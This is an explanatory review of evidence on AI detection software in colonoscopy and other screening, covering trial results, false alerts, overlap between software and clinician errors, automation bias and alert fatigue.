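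The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The measure does not show what share of adenomas endoscopists find, because nobody knows how many they miss. Some trials estimate the number missed by giving each patient two colonoscopies in a row and counting the adenomas found only in the second.

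Pooled randomised trials show a clear benefit. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a 2025 review, describes a meta-analysis of 44 trials by Soleymanjahi and colleagues in which alerts raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In the trials with two colonoscopies, alerts reduced the share of adenomas missed from 35.3% to 16.1%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients, found that three of the systems raised the adenoma detection rate by 15% to 26% in relative terms.

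Results from everyday practice are less consistent. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of patients having ordinary diagnostic, screening or follow-up colonoscopies at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. The trial found almost no difference in adenoma detection. The paper also describes COLO-GENIUS, a single-centre randomised trial of over 2,000 patients, which found a small gain.

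Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, studied polyp-detection software that Stanford's largest outpatient unit installed for three months. The 24 endoscopists had standard training and could choose whether to switch it on, and did so in 97% of eligible colonoscopies. Their detection rate was no higher than before, and a comparison with five units that did not have the software also showed no significant effect. But in *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, three doctors at a rural medical centre, none of them a specialist in digestive disease, found adenomas more often after the centre introduced the software.

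| Evidence | Adenoma detection rate with alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 44 randomised trials, pooled | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| COLO-GENIUS, randomised | 37.5% | 33.7% |
| Maas and colleagues, randomised | 38.4% | 37.7% |
| Ladabaum and colleagues, before and after | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| Rural medical centre, before and after | 35.8% | 30.1% |

Many of the additional adenomas are small and unlikely to become dangerous. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, alerts raised the detection of advanced growths only from 11.5% to 12.7% in pooled trials. The review adds that current clinical guidance does not recommend for or against routine use, because the evidence on outcomes that matter to patients is very uncertain. However, Maas and colleagues found 0.30 sessile serrated lesions per colonoscopy with the software, compared with 0.19 without it. These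 growths are hard to see and can also lead to cancer, but the difference was a secondary result and only just significant.

### Why the results differ

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Maas and colleagues planned their trial assuming that endoscopists without alerts would find adenomas in 18% of patients. The true figure was 38%, and they enrolled too few patients to detect a modest gain. Their confidence interval runs from a loss of 7.8 percentage points to a gain of 9.3, which includes the 8-point gain in the pooled trials. The Stanford result is similarly imprecise. However, chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a meta-analysis of everyday-practice studies by Patel and colleagues also found no significant benefit for endoscopists who had finished training.

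Alerts may also add little where endoscopists already find most adenomas. In a randomised trial of 1,373 patients reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, detection rates were 54.7% with the software and 53.9% without it. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,356 people, also where detection rates were high. They found a significant gain only among people who had tested positive for blood in their stool, and it came from very small adenomas. But high starting rates cannot easily explain the Stanford result, because endoscopists there who had previously found relatively few adenomas did not improve either.

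Experience may matter more than the starting rate. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with alerts. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, this rate rose from 31.9% before the alerts to 39.5% with them. The six experienced endoscopists started from a lower rate, 28.3%, but it did not rise with alerts, when it was 26.7%.

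The fixed order of the Norwegian study makes the effect of alerts harder to separate from that of practice, because the less experienced endoscopists had been improving for months before the alerts arrived. But after adjusting for differences between patients, their detection rate without alerts was about the same at the end as at the beginning, which suggests practice was not the main cause. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, also found the largest difference among trainees, whose detection rate was 42.9% with alerts and 21.5% without. Their study was small and compared patients from different years, so it adds only modest support.

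The conditions of a trial could raise detection. Endoscopists know when they are using the software, and in many trials they also knew what the researchers hoped to find. Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that this encouraged them to expose more of the bowel lining or examine it more carefully. At Stanford, nobody told the endoscopists about any hypothesis. If this explanation is right, some of the benefit in randomised trials comes from greater effort during colonoscopies with the software, and hospitals that install it outside a trial should expect a smaller benefit.

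### Whether endoscopists inspect what the software marks

An alert cannot help if the endoscopist ignores it or looks too late. In *Real-time colorectal polyp detection using a novel computer-aided detection system (CADe)*, a feasibility study with eight endoscopists, the system's detection boxes appeared on a second screen, and endoscopists were supposed to look at it when they heard a sound. In many cases, the box had disappeared by the time they looked.

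Looking promptly at a polyp does not guarantee detecting it. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* used eye tracking to distinguish "gaze errors", in which trainees and medical students never looked at the polyp, from "cognitive errors", in which they looked at it but did not recognise it. A box placed by the software can correct a gaze error by drawing attention to the polyp. It corrects a cognitive error only if the person reconsiders, and an endoscopist who has already decided a bump is harmless may assume the software is wrong.

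Ladabaum and colleagues raise the possibility that endoscopists at Stanford dismissed correct alerts, but they did not record how often this happened. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) surveyed the endoscopists and interviewed 11 of them for *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*. Some interviewees suggested that their colleagues had mistaken boxes around real polyps for false alerts. In the survey, 43% said they were bothered by boxes where there was no polyp, and 57% had turned off the sound.

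Distrust does not seem to explain the result. After using the software, 81% of the endoscopists said they trusted it to detect polyps visible on the screen, and 72% wanted it for all their colonoscopies. Only two of 21 thought it had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed. After learning the trial's results, 62% accepted the most popular explanation, that the software may not have found many additional polyps. Watkins and colleagues report that fewer accepted the other explanations, though people's memories of ignoring alerts are weak evidence of how often they did so.

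Attention to alerts may also decline during a working day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, found that with alerts, the detection rate was 49.9% in each endoscopist's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without alerts, it stayed at about 40% throughout the day. Fatigue from repeated alerts would explain this, but the researchers did not observe whether endoscopists looked at the alert boxes less often later in the day.

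The software could also make endoscopists search less thoroughly. It analyses only what the camera shows, so it cannot mark a polyp hidden behind a fold. Ladabaum and colleagues worry that the software gives endoscopists a false sense of security and leads them to expose less of the lining. They also worry that some endoscopists may have ignored suspicious growths because no box appeared. Either behaviour would be automation bias and could cancel out the benefit of the alerts.

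The evidence is thin and mixed. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used detection software, which may mean they searched less of the image. However, 48% of the Stanford endoscopists said the software made them concentrate more on exposing the lining.

Trials that give each patient two colonoscopies could provide a better test. If the second colonoscopy reveals an adenoma, researchers can check the video of the first to see whether the adenoma appeared on screen and whether the software marked it. For the comparison group, they can run the software on the video afterwards. They could then compare how often endoscopists with and without alerts missed adenomas that the software did not mark, and how often they never brought an adenoma into view.

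## Why are some false alerts easy to dismiss?

A false alert does little harm if the person checking it can see immediately that it is false. Goddard gave this as one explanation for the studies that found no automation bias. For example, colonoscopy software sometimes draws a box around a bubble, which an endoscopist can recognize at a glance and ignore. But if the software marks a thickened fold that looks like a flat polyp, the endoscopist may agree with it even after going back to the raw data, because the same appearance misleads people too.

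The argument is plausible, but it assumes that software and people make different mistakes. Comparisons in colonoscopy and breast screening suggest that this is only partly true, and that how easily a person can dismiss a false alert also depends on what else they can look at.

### Error overlap

Error overlap is the degree to which a person and a machine make mistakes on the same cases or in the same way. Software that misses the same targets as the person adds few detections. When software gives false alerts on healthy things that the person also finds suspicious, it adds false calls, because checking those alerts does not expose the error.

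Suppose a person examines 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain a target, and misses 20 of the targets. The software flags 12 of those 20, and the person accepts 9 of the 12 after a second look, so the number of targets found rises from 80 to 89. The software also gives 500 false alerts on cases that the person had correctly judged normal. How many of these the person accepts depends on how closely they resemble real targets.

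| | False alerts look unlike targets | False alerts resemble targets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 500 false alerts accepted | 2% | 20% |
| Extra false calls | 10 | 100 |
| Extra targets found | 9 | 9 |
| Extra false calls per extra target | 1.1 | 11.1 |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, so the difference would not show up in its own detection rate or false-alert count. In the German breast-screening study, radiologists using AI recalled between four and five women without cancer for each cancer they found. By that standard, one extra false call per extra cancer would be low, and eleven would be high.

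The person in the example also appears to discriminate better when the false alerts look unlike targets. Accepting 75% of the correct alerts and 2% of the false ones gives a d′ of about 2.7, while accepting 75% and 20% gives about 1.5. This difference comes from the software's errors, since the person's skill is the same in both columns.

The software helps less when it misses the same targets as the person. If it flagged only 4 of the 20 targets the person missed, the person would find 3 more at the same rate of acceptance, but would still have 500 false alerts to check.

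### Counting false alerts in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy provides some of the most detailed counts of false alerts. Young, Edwards and Singh (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, describe an analysis by Hassan and colleagues of procedures from a randomised trial. The software gave an average of 27.3 false alerts per colonoscopy. Only 5.7% of them led the endoscopist to spend extra time looking, and each of those took about 4.8 seconds:

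27.3 × 0.057 ≈ 1.6 extra inspections per colonoscopy

1.6 × 4.8 seconds ≈ 7.5 seconds per colonoscopy

In an average procedure, the endoscopist passed over almost 26 false alerts without stopping and inspected one or two. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh, who work for the maker of the software, give matching figures in *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* (2023). They report 1.6 relevant false alerts, which take less than 10 seconds, or about 1% of the time endoscopists spend withdrawing the camera.

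These figures fit the idea that most false alerts are easy to recognise but do not prove it. Young and colleagues report that 91% of false alerts last less than half a second. An endoscopist may pass over an alert because it is obviously wrong, or because the box disappears before anyone can inspect what is in it.

Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, also doubt that false alerts have no clinical effect. They point out that Hassan and colleagues examined only 40 of the trial's 342 procedures with the software, and that procedures with more false alerts tended to have longer withdrawal times (a correlation of 0.5). The correlation is hard to interpret, since a longer withdrawal also gives the software more time to produce false alerts. But timing doesn't capture distraction, so the 7.5-second figure may understate the burden of false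 alerts.

Other studies report far fewer false alerts. Hsieh and colleagues found averages of 0.07 to 0.2 per colonoscopy in trials and 26 to 27 in analyses of video, even when the videos came from the same trial. The main reason is that the video analysts counted every activation, however brief, while some of the trials counted only boxes that kept following an object. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports 52 false alerts in 150 colonoscopies, or 0.35 each. Faeces caused 56% of them and folds 19%. Such low counts leave out most of the brief alerts that endoscopists ignore, so they are a better measure of how many alerts need attention than of how many appear on the screen.

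As part of the research for *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, Heinlein (2026) watched colonoscopies in German hospitals, four of them with AI. One specialist passed over several areas the software had marked, saying "That's nothing" each time. Although each alert was easy to dismiss, the boxes annoyed her, and she switched the software off a few minutes after praising it as ten extra eyes.

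In another procedure, a junior doctor and a nurse could not decide whether a marked area was a polyp. They injected saline under it to make its outline clearer, but after several attempts they still could not tell. They debated whether to take a sample, then called in a specialist, who looked at the screen and ruled out a polyp. This alert and a box that flashed over a bubble would each count as one false alert.

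### Do software and endoscopists make the same mistakes?

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, tested the assumption by having software and endoscopists mark the same images. They photographed a small polyp and a nearby polyp-free area in each of 116 patients. They took each picture twice, once with the bowel fully inflated and once after letting out some air so that the lining wrinkled, which gave 464 images. Seven endoscopists, each with more than ten years' experience, marked anything they suspected was a polyp. The table shows how often the endoscopists and the software marked something in a polyp-free image.

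| Polyp-free images | Software | Endoscopists, average |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel inflated (116 images) | 4.3% | 13.3% |
| Bowel partly deflated (116 images) | 22.4% | 15.9% |
| All (232 images) | 13.4% | 14.6% |

Folds caused the most false marks for both the software and the endoscopists. The endoscopists also marked a wider range of harmless things than the software did, including bubbles, reflections and liquid. These results weaken the claim that software errs on things no trained person would mistake for a polyp. Experienced endoscopists sometimes mistook even bubbles, the usual example of an obvious error, for polyps when they had only a still image taken from at least 3 centimetres away.

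The software and the endoscopists could have similar error rates whether or not they wrongly marked the same images. If the software and a typical endoscopist made their mistakes independently, they would have only four or five wrongly marked images in common out of the 232 without polyps. If their errors overlapped completely, they would have 31 in common.

The effect of deflating the bowel suggests that the software's errors only partly overlapped with the endoscopists'. The software wrongly marked 5 images of the inflated bowel and 26 of the deflated bowel, while the endoscopists' average rose only from about 15 to about 18. Some of the wrinkles that triggered the software's false alerts probably did not mislead most of the endoscopists. This inference is indirect, though, and the difference between the software and the endoscopists on images of the deflated bowel could be due to chance.

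The endoscopists used red boxes where they were confident of a polyp and blue boxes where they only suspected one. Their red boxes fell on only 1.5% of the polyp-free images, so about nine in ten of their false marks were suspicions. In a real colonoscopy, they could have moved the camera closer to check these. Without the suspicions, their detection rate would have dropped from 87.6% to 74.6%.

Lei and colleagues use this habit of suspecting and then checking to distinguish two kinds of false alert. An endoscopist can recognise "single-glance errors" immediately in a close-up view. Other false alerts mark something that looks like a polyp from a distance, such as a raised or reddened area with a clear edge. Lei and colleagues argue that these areas deserve a closer look even if they turn out to be nothing, and that careful endoscopists inspect many such areas unprompted without thinking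 of them as errors. Lei and colleagues suggest using different colours or shapes for the boxes around definite polyps and uncertain findings, but did not test this.

The distinction is useful because a false alert worth inspecting reflects a reasonable suspicion, while one that can be dismissed at a glance is only a distraction. It also matters for safety when the software and the endoscopist make the same mistake. A fold may mislead both from a distance but be easy to rule out up close, so the shared mistake leads to a commission error only if the endoscopist still makes it after a closer look.

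Results from moving video appear to contradict those from still images. Misumi, Nonaka and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of the Ability of Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection*, compared software with six endoscopists on the same 21 recorded colonoscopies. The software gave 53 false alerts, while the three experts averaged 24 and the three beginners 14. About half of the software's false alerts were on real but harmless growths, mostly a type of polyp its designers intended it to mark. Where there was no growth or other lesion, the software gave 25 false alerts, the experts averaged 9.7 and the beginners 1.7.

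The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Misumi and colleagues asked the endoscopists to press a stopwatch when they recognised a lesion as an adenoma or cancer, which is a stricter standard than suspecting a polyp. The study therefore compared areas the software flagged as suspicious with lesions the endoscopists had already judged to be adenomas or cancers. When Lei and colleagues counted only confident marks, their endoscopists also made far fewer false marks than the software.

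A randomised trial offers a fairer comparison, because its human observers did the same task as the software. In *Artificial intelligence empowers the second-observer strategy for colonoscopy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) assigned 1,261 patients to colonoscopy with either software or a second human observer. The observers were trainees who had taken part in 100 to 500 colonoscopies. They watched the screen and used a laser pointer to show the endoscopist possible polyps. The table gives the causes of the false alerts.

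| What the alert fell on | Software (636 patients) | Human observer (625 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrinkled lining | 35 | 119 |
| Blood vessels | 34 | 35 |
| Inflammation | 23 | 9 |
| Faeces or undigested debris | 26 | 19 |
| Bubbles | 3 | 9 |
| Bleeding | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 191 |

Almost everything that caused false alerts from the software also caused them from the trainees, but in different proportions. Wrinkles accounted for 62% of the trainees' false alerts and 29% of the software's. The software was more likely than the trainees to mark inflamed tissue.

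The totals are biased in the software's favor, because Wang and colleagues counted a box only if it kept following an object, but counted every place an observer wrongly pointed. Endoscopists also had to inflate the bowel fully before withdrawing the camera. Judging by the results from still images, this would have prevented many false alerts on folds. The trial also isn't fully independent support for the later study of still images, since both tested versions of the same program and shared several researchers.

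### Dismissing false alerts on mammograms

An endoscopist can move closer to a suspicious area in the bowel, but a radiologist reading a mammogram has only the images and, in many screening programmes, the woman's earlier mammograms. If many false alerts in colonoscopy are easy to dismiss because the endoscopist can look more closely, false alerts on mammograms should be harder to dismiss.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examines how radiologists respond to such errors. Either an AI or one of five radiologists first marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women. Four other radiologists then reviewed the marked mammograms and could accept, reject or add marks. How often they corrected a false AI mark depended on what the AI had marked.

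| What the false AI mark fell on | Corrected by the second reader |
|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications (larger calcium deposits, usually harmless) | 63% (29 of 46) |
| Microcalcifications (tiny deposits, sometimes a sign of cancer) | 46% (81 of 177) |
| Benign masses | 21% (9 of 42) |

Error overlap would predict this pattern, because a benign mass can look much like cancer and a large calcium deposit usually does not. But even for the large deposits, the second readers left more than a third of the false marks in place. The share of false alerts that people dismiss quickly in colonoscopy can't be assumed to apply to mammograms.

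The second readers were better at correcting the AI's errors than other radiologists' errors. Whether the first reading was right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. The AI's errors may have been easier to recognise. Distrust could also have contributed, since the readers had seen a summary of the AI's common failures and corrected more errors when they knew the source of the first reading (19.1% compared with 13.6%).

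Second readers accepted a smaller share of false marks from the AI than from a radiologist, but the AI made so many more of them that final specificity was still lower, at 79.5% when the AI read first and 83.6% when a radiologist did. The second readers also rejected 13 correct AI marks on cancers, most of them small masses or subtle differences between the breasts, so a mark that is easy to dismiss is not always false.

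Sossavi and colleagues did not provide earlier mammograms, which might have helped. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) examined their effect using mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme. They selected 120 that two AI models both ranked among the 5% most suspicious, although the women remained free of cancer in later screening. Calcium deposits alone accounted for 72% of one model's marks and 68% of the other's. Masses with spiky edges, the most common feature in a comparison group of cancers, did not appear among the false alerts.

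Two radiologists then reviewed the marked areas. They judged 93% of the mammograms normal when they had an earlier one for comparison, but only 58% when they did not. An earlier image can show that a deposit has been there unchanged for years. Designers may therefore expose more false alerts by putting the earlier mammogram beside the alert than by improving the alert itself.

The 93% is probably too high for everyday practice, because the reviewing radiologists knew that none of these women had cancer. The study also cannot show how much AI and human errors overlap, because Martiniussen and colleagues included only mammograms that both original radiologists had judged normal. This excluded any false alert on something that had also looked suspicious to one of them.

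*Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector*, a study of past screening mammograms, included women who had a biopsy after screening and turned out not to have cancer. Of these women, 57% had the biopsy because radiologists recalled them, while the AI would have flagged only 15%. Women often have such biopsies because a radiologist was suspicious, so the group contains an unusually large number of human errors, and the comparison may overstate how many of radiologists' mistakes the AI avoids.

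The same study found evidence that the AI and radiologists share a weakness. Both were more likely to raise a false suspicion in healthy women who had had a benign biopsy than in those who had never had a biopsy, even though the radiologists knew the biopsy result and the AI did not. The AI flagged 8.5% of the first group and 3.6% of the second, while radiologists recalled 8.5% and 2.8%.

For a better estimate, the AI and radiologists would need to read the same unselected mammograms independently, and researchers would then count the healthy women whom both found suspicious. Published studies seldom give this much detail. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review covering 447,676 screening examinations, found that researchers mostly report how many false positives and missed cancers an AI produces, and rarely report other kinds of error,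 such as marking the wrong place.

### Artefacts in brain recordings

Many false alarms in newborn brain monitoring may seem easy to dismiss because they come from breathing, sweat or someone patting the baby. Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues (2016), in *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, sorted false alarms by cause. They ran recordings from 20 babies through an early version of the algorithm later used in the newborn seizure trial. Breathing caused the most false alarms. The second largest group had no visible artefact, and the third came from sweat.

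Breathing can produce an artefact in the recording, a regular rhythm that closely resembles a seizure, so the algorithm often gives it a high seizure probability. A nurse at the cot might notice that the rhythm matches the movement of the baby's chest. In false alerts without an artefact, the baby's normal brain activity was often highly rhythmic, and nothing at the bedside would reveal the error. A false alarm that an expert can dismiss in seconds may therefore convince a nurse or doctor with little training in reading these recordings.

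False alarms also clustered in particular babies. At the most sensitive setting, one baby accounted for 232 of the 278 false alarms caused by breathing, and another for 104 of the 149 caused by sweat. Staff might soon learn what was setting off the alarm in these babies and check each alarm faster. But they might also be too quick to blame breathing when a baby had a real seizure.

Raising the alarm threshold removed many of the false alarms caused by sweat but fewer of those caused by breathing, because the breathing rhythm looked more like a seizure. A stricter threshold can therefore reduce the number of false alarms but leave ones that are harder to dismiss on average.

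### Choosing which false alerts to remove

Endoscopists can prevent some false alerts by improving the raw data. Inflating the bowel smooths out folds. Water exchange, which means pumping water in and sucking it out again while inserting the camera, washes away bubbles and faeces. Young and colleagues describe a study by Tang and colleagues in which water exchange reduced false alerts from both.

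Designers can also hide any alert that lasts less than a set time. This would remove most false alerts in colonoscopy, but perhaps also some of the most useful correct ones, because a brief alert may be the only warning of a polyp about to leave the screen. Hsieh and colleagues cite a video analysis in which the polyps that endoscopists missed had been on screen for less time than those they found.

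Reducing the total number of false alerts does not necessarily reduce the number that need checking. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh report that a newer version of their company's software gave fewer false alerts lasting under half a second but more that lasted longer, at most one extra per patient. Fewer short alerts should make the screen less distracting, but endoscopists are more likely to stop and inspect the longer ones.

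In the invented example, removing all 490 false alerts that the person already dismisses would save them time, and they might pay more attention to the remaining alerts. But the 10 extra false calls would still occur. Preventing those requires removing the false alerts that people accept, which may be only a small part of the total and are harder to remove without also losing real targets.

Another approach is to have someone else remove the obvious errors. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* (McWilliam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial that will do this with a device that records brain activity from under the scalp for six months. In earlier testing on nine people, the detection software gave about 5.5 false detections a day, or roughly 1,000 per patient over the length of the trial. Technicians will remove the detections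 they suspect are false before the patient's doctor sees the results. The doctor will have much less to check, but any false detections that remain will be ones a trained technician did not recognise as false.

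## When do alerts mislead people or go unheeded?

The false alerts most likely to cause wrong decisions are those that still resemble real targets on a second look. When most alerts are false, people may also dismiss a correct one. They may miss a target they would have found on their own if no alert marks it. These problems are hard to fix together because a stricter threshold removes some false alerts but leaves more real targets unmarked.

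### False alerts that look like real targets

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding. Radiologists look for aneurysms on scans of the blood vessels, but some normal vessels look much like aneurysms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied how radiologists respond when commercial software mistakenly marks these normal vessels as aneurysms.

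Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Ten scans had at least one false mark, and the other ten had only correct marks. Five of the false marks fell on loops in a vessel, three on funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, and two on small branching arteries. The radiologists first saw five examples in which the software was right, and they looked at its marks before the original images. They then rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how they judged the falsely marked places, with 30 judgements for each group of three radiologists.

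| Radiologists' experience | Rated 1, without AI | Rated 1, with AI | Follow-up MRI advised, without AI | Follow-up MRI advised, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

Only the inexperienced group's ratings changed significantly. Even without the software, all three groups found more than a third of these vessels at least slightly suspicious, so their errors overlapped considerably with the software's. But the marks also created new suspicion, since most of the ratings that rose with the software had been "certainly no aneurysm" without it.

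The three very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study resisted wrong output much better than the radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by almost 37 percentage points. This may be because the aneurysm software marked a place to check instead of suggesting a grade, and radiologists could view the vessel from other angles. However, three people are too few to show that experience protects against this kind of error.

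The software also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Whether this benefit outweighs the false alerts depends on how rare aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have one, and that software detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly leaves 83.5% of healthy scans unmarked. Among 1,000 people, it would mark about 18 scans that show an aneurysm and 162 that don't, so only one marked scan in ten would show one. If inexperienced radiologists responded as they did in the experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms and advise about 65 more follow-up scans because of false alerts. This is a rough projection from three readers, but it shows how false alerts that do modest harm in an experiment can do much more in practice.

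In the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists did worse when an AI marked the mammograms first than when another radiologist did. They detected 85% of the cancers with the AI, compared with 91%. After adjustment to a realistic cancer rate, they would also have recalled more women, 208 per 1,000 compared with 168.

Radiologists may order some follow-up tests even when they doubt the alert. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy about a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Better discrimination would not prevent these unnecessary tests. Kim and colleagues call for clearer guidelines and legislation but did not test either.

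A simpler response is to warn people that alerts can be wrong. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. In each, 40 participants without medical training searched mammograms on which red boxes marked possible cancers. In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancer, and half read that incorrect boxes could make them miss one. This mild warning had no detectable effect.

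In the second experiment, the researchers told one group that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored, and told the other to use them. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group made fewer false calls and missed fewer cancers. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell cancer from healthy tissue, was also higher on these images, so they were not just less willing to report cancer. They still benefited from correct boxes. In the third experiment, only 10% of images contained a cancer, down from 50%. The strong warning again reduced false calls but did not reduce missed cancers.

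These results may overstate the benefit of a warning, because some of the difference could come from telling the comparison group to rely on the boxes. Participants in the second experiment also averaged less than two seconds per image, far less than a radiologist would spend. And a hospital that installs detection software is unlikely to tell its radiologists to ignore it.

### Too many alerts

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low, so many alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which people trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often after many false alarms. In health care, the usual term is alert fatigue, a decline in attention among people who receive many alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*,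 doctors dismiss some kinds of drug-safety alert more than 90% of the time, and this can become a habit and lead them to overlook correct alerts.

A high dismissal rate does not by itself show alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a doctor may have a good reason to dismiss an alert, such as a known exception or a duplicate message. If 92 of 100 alerts are false, a doctor who checks every one carefully will dismiss 92. Fatigue is a problem if the doctor also dismisses some of the eight real ones.

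*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of UK hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and dismissed more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. This is consistent with fatigue, but nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts or a larger share of false alerts.

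People may ignore a correct alert when it appears among many false ones. Alberdi and colleagues give the example of a mammogram on which the software marks a real cancer and also many obviously harmless places. The radiologist may conclude that the marks on this image have nothing to do with cancer and pass over the correct one. This can be a reasonable inference, because false alerts often cluster. In the newborn brain recordings that Mathieson and colleagues analysed, a single baby accounted for most of the false alarms caused by breathing. Several easily dismissed false alerts may therefore do more harm together than just taking a few seconds each to dismiss.

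*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alerts affect people doing a computer-security task. Intrusion detection systems monitor a network for signs of attack, and up to 99% of their alerts can be false. The researchers recruited 52 participants through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and security office, and had them play junior analysts.

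Each alert concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time, such as Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours. Someone might have stolen the user's password, or the user might have connected through a virtual private network, which can make a person appear to be elsewhere. Participants had a guide to help them judge the alerts, and decided which to pass to a senior analyst. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a group in which either 25 or 43 of the 50 alerts were false. The table gives the median for each group.

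| | 50% false alerts | 86% false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks passed on (detection rate) | 83% | 86% |
| Alerts passed on that were real attacks (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 76% |
| Time to judge all the alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision came from the mix of false alerts and real attacks, not from worse judgement. The group averages imply that participants wrongly passed on about 28% of false alerts in the 50% group and 23% in the 86% group. The 86% group made more of these mistakes in total because they saw many more false alerts. They also had only seven real attacks to find, which lowered precision further.

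The time spent on each alert is better evidence that false alerts affected people's behaviour. Participants in the 86% group averaged 21.4 seconds per alert, compared with 15.6 in the 50% group. People who dismissed alerts out of habit would have spent less time on them, not more. One explanation in the paper is that people who saw few real attacks had more difficulty learning to recognise them.

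Average detection was 78% in the 50% group and 69% in the 86% group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. The task also took less than an hour, whereas security analysts may see false alerts every day for years. According to the paper, Sawyer and Hancock, who studied how people detect malicious emails, found that detection fell only when 99% of cases were harmless.

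*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a prototype of polyp-detection software for colonoscopy with a later version. Both found all 80 polyps in test videos, but the prototype gave 3.28 false alerts a minute and the later version gave 1.24. Eight experienced endoscopists at a health centre in Seoul then examined 3,047 people with one of the two systems or with neither.

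| | No software | Prototype (more false alerts) | Later version (fewer false alerts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients with no clinically significant growth, among those who had growths removed | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

Endoscopists found adenomas in significantly more patients when using the later version of the software than when using the prototype or no software, after adjustment for age, sex and inspection time. The gain over no software was largest among endoscopists who had previously found fewer adenomas. With the prototype, endoscopists did not find more adenomas and were more likely to remove only harmless tissue.

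Chung and colleagues suggest that frequent false alerts distracted the endoscopists and led them to miss real growths, but they did not observe whether the endoscopists ignored correct alerts. The unnecessary removals suggest that endoscopists took some of the prototype's alerts too seriously, which is a different problem from alert fatigue.

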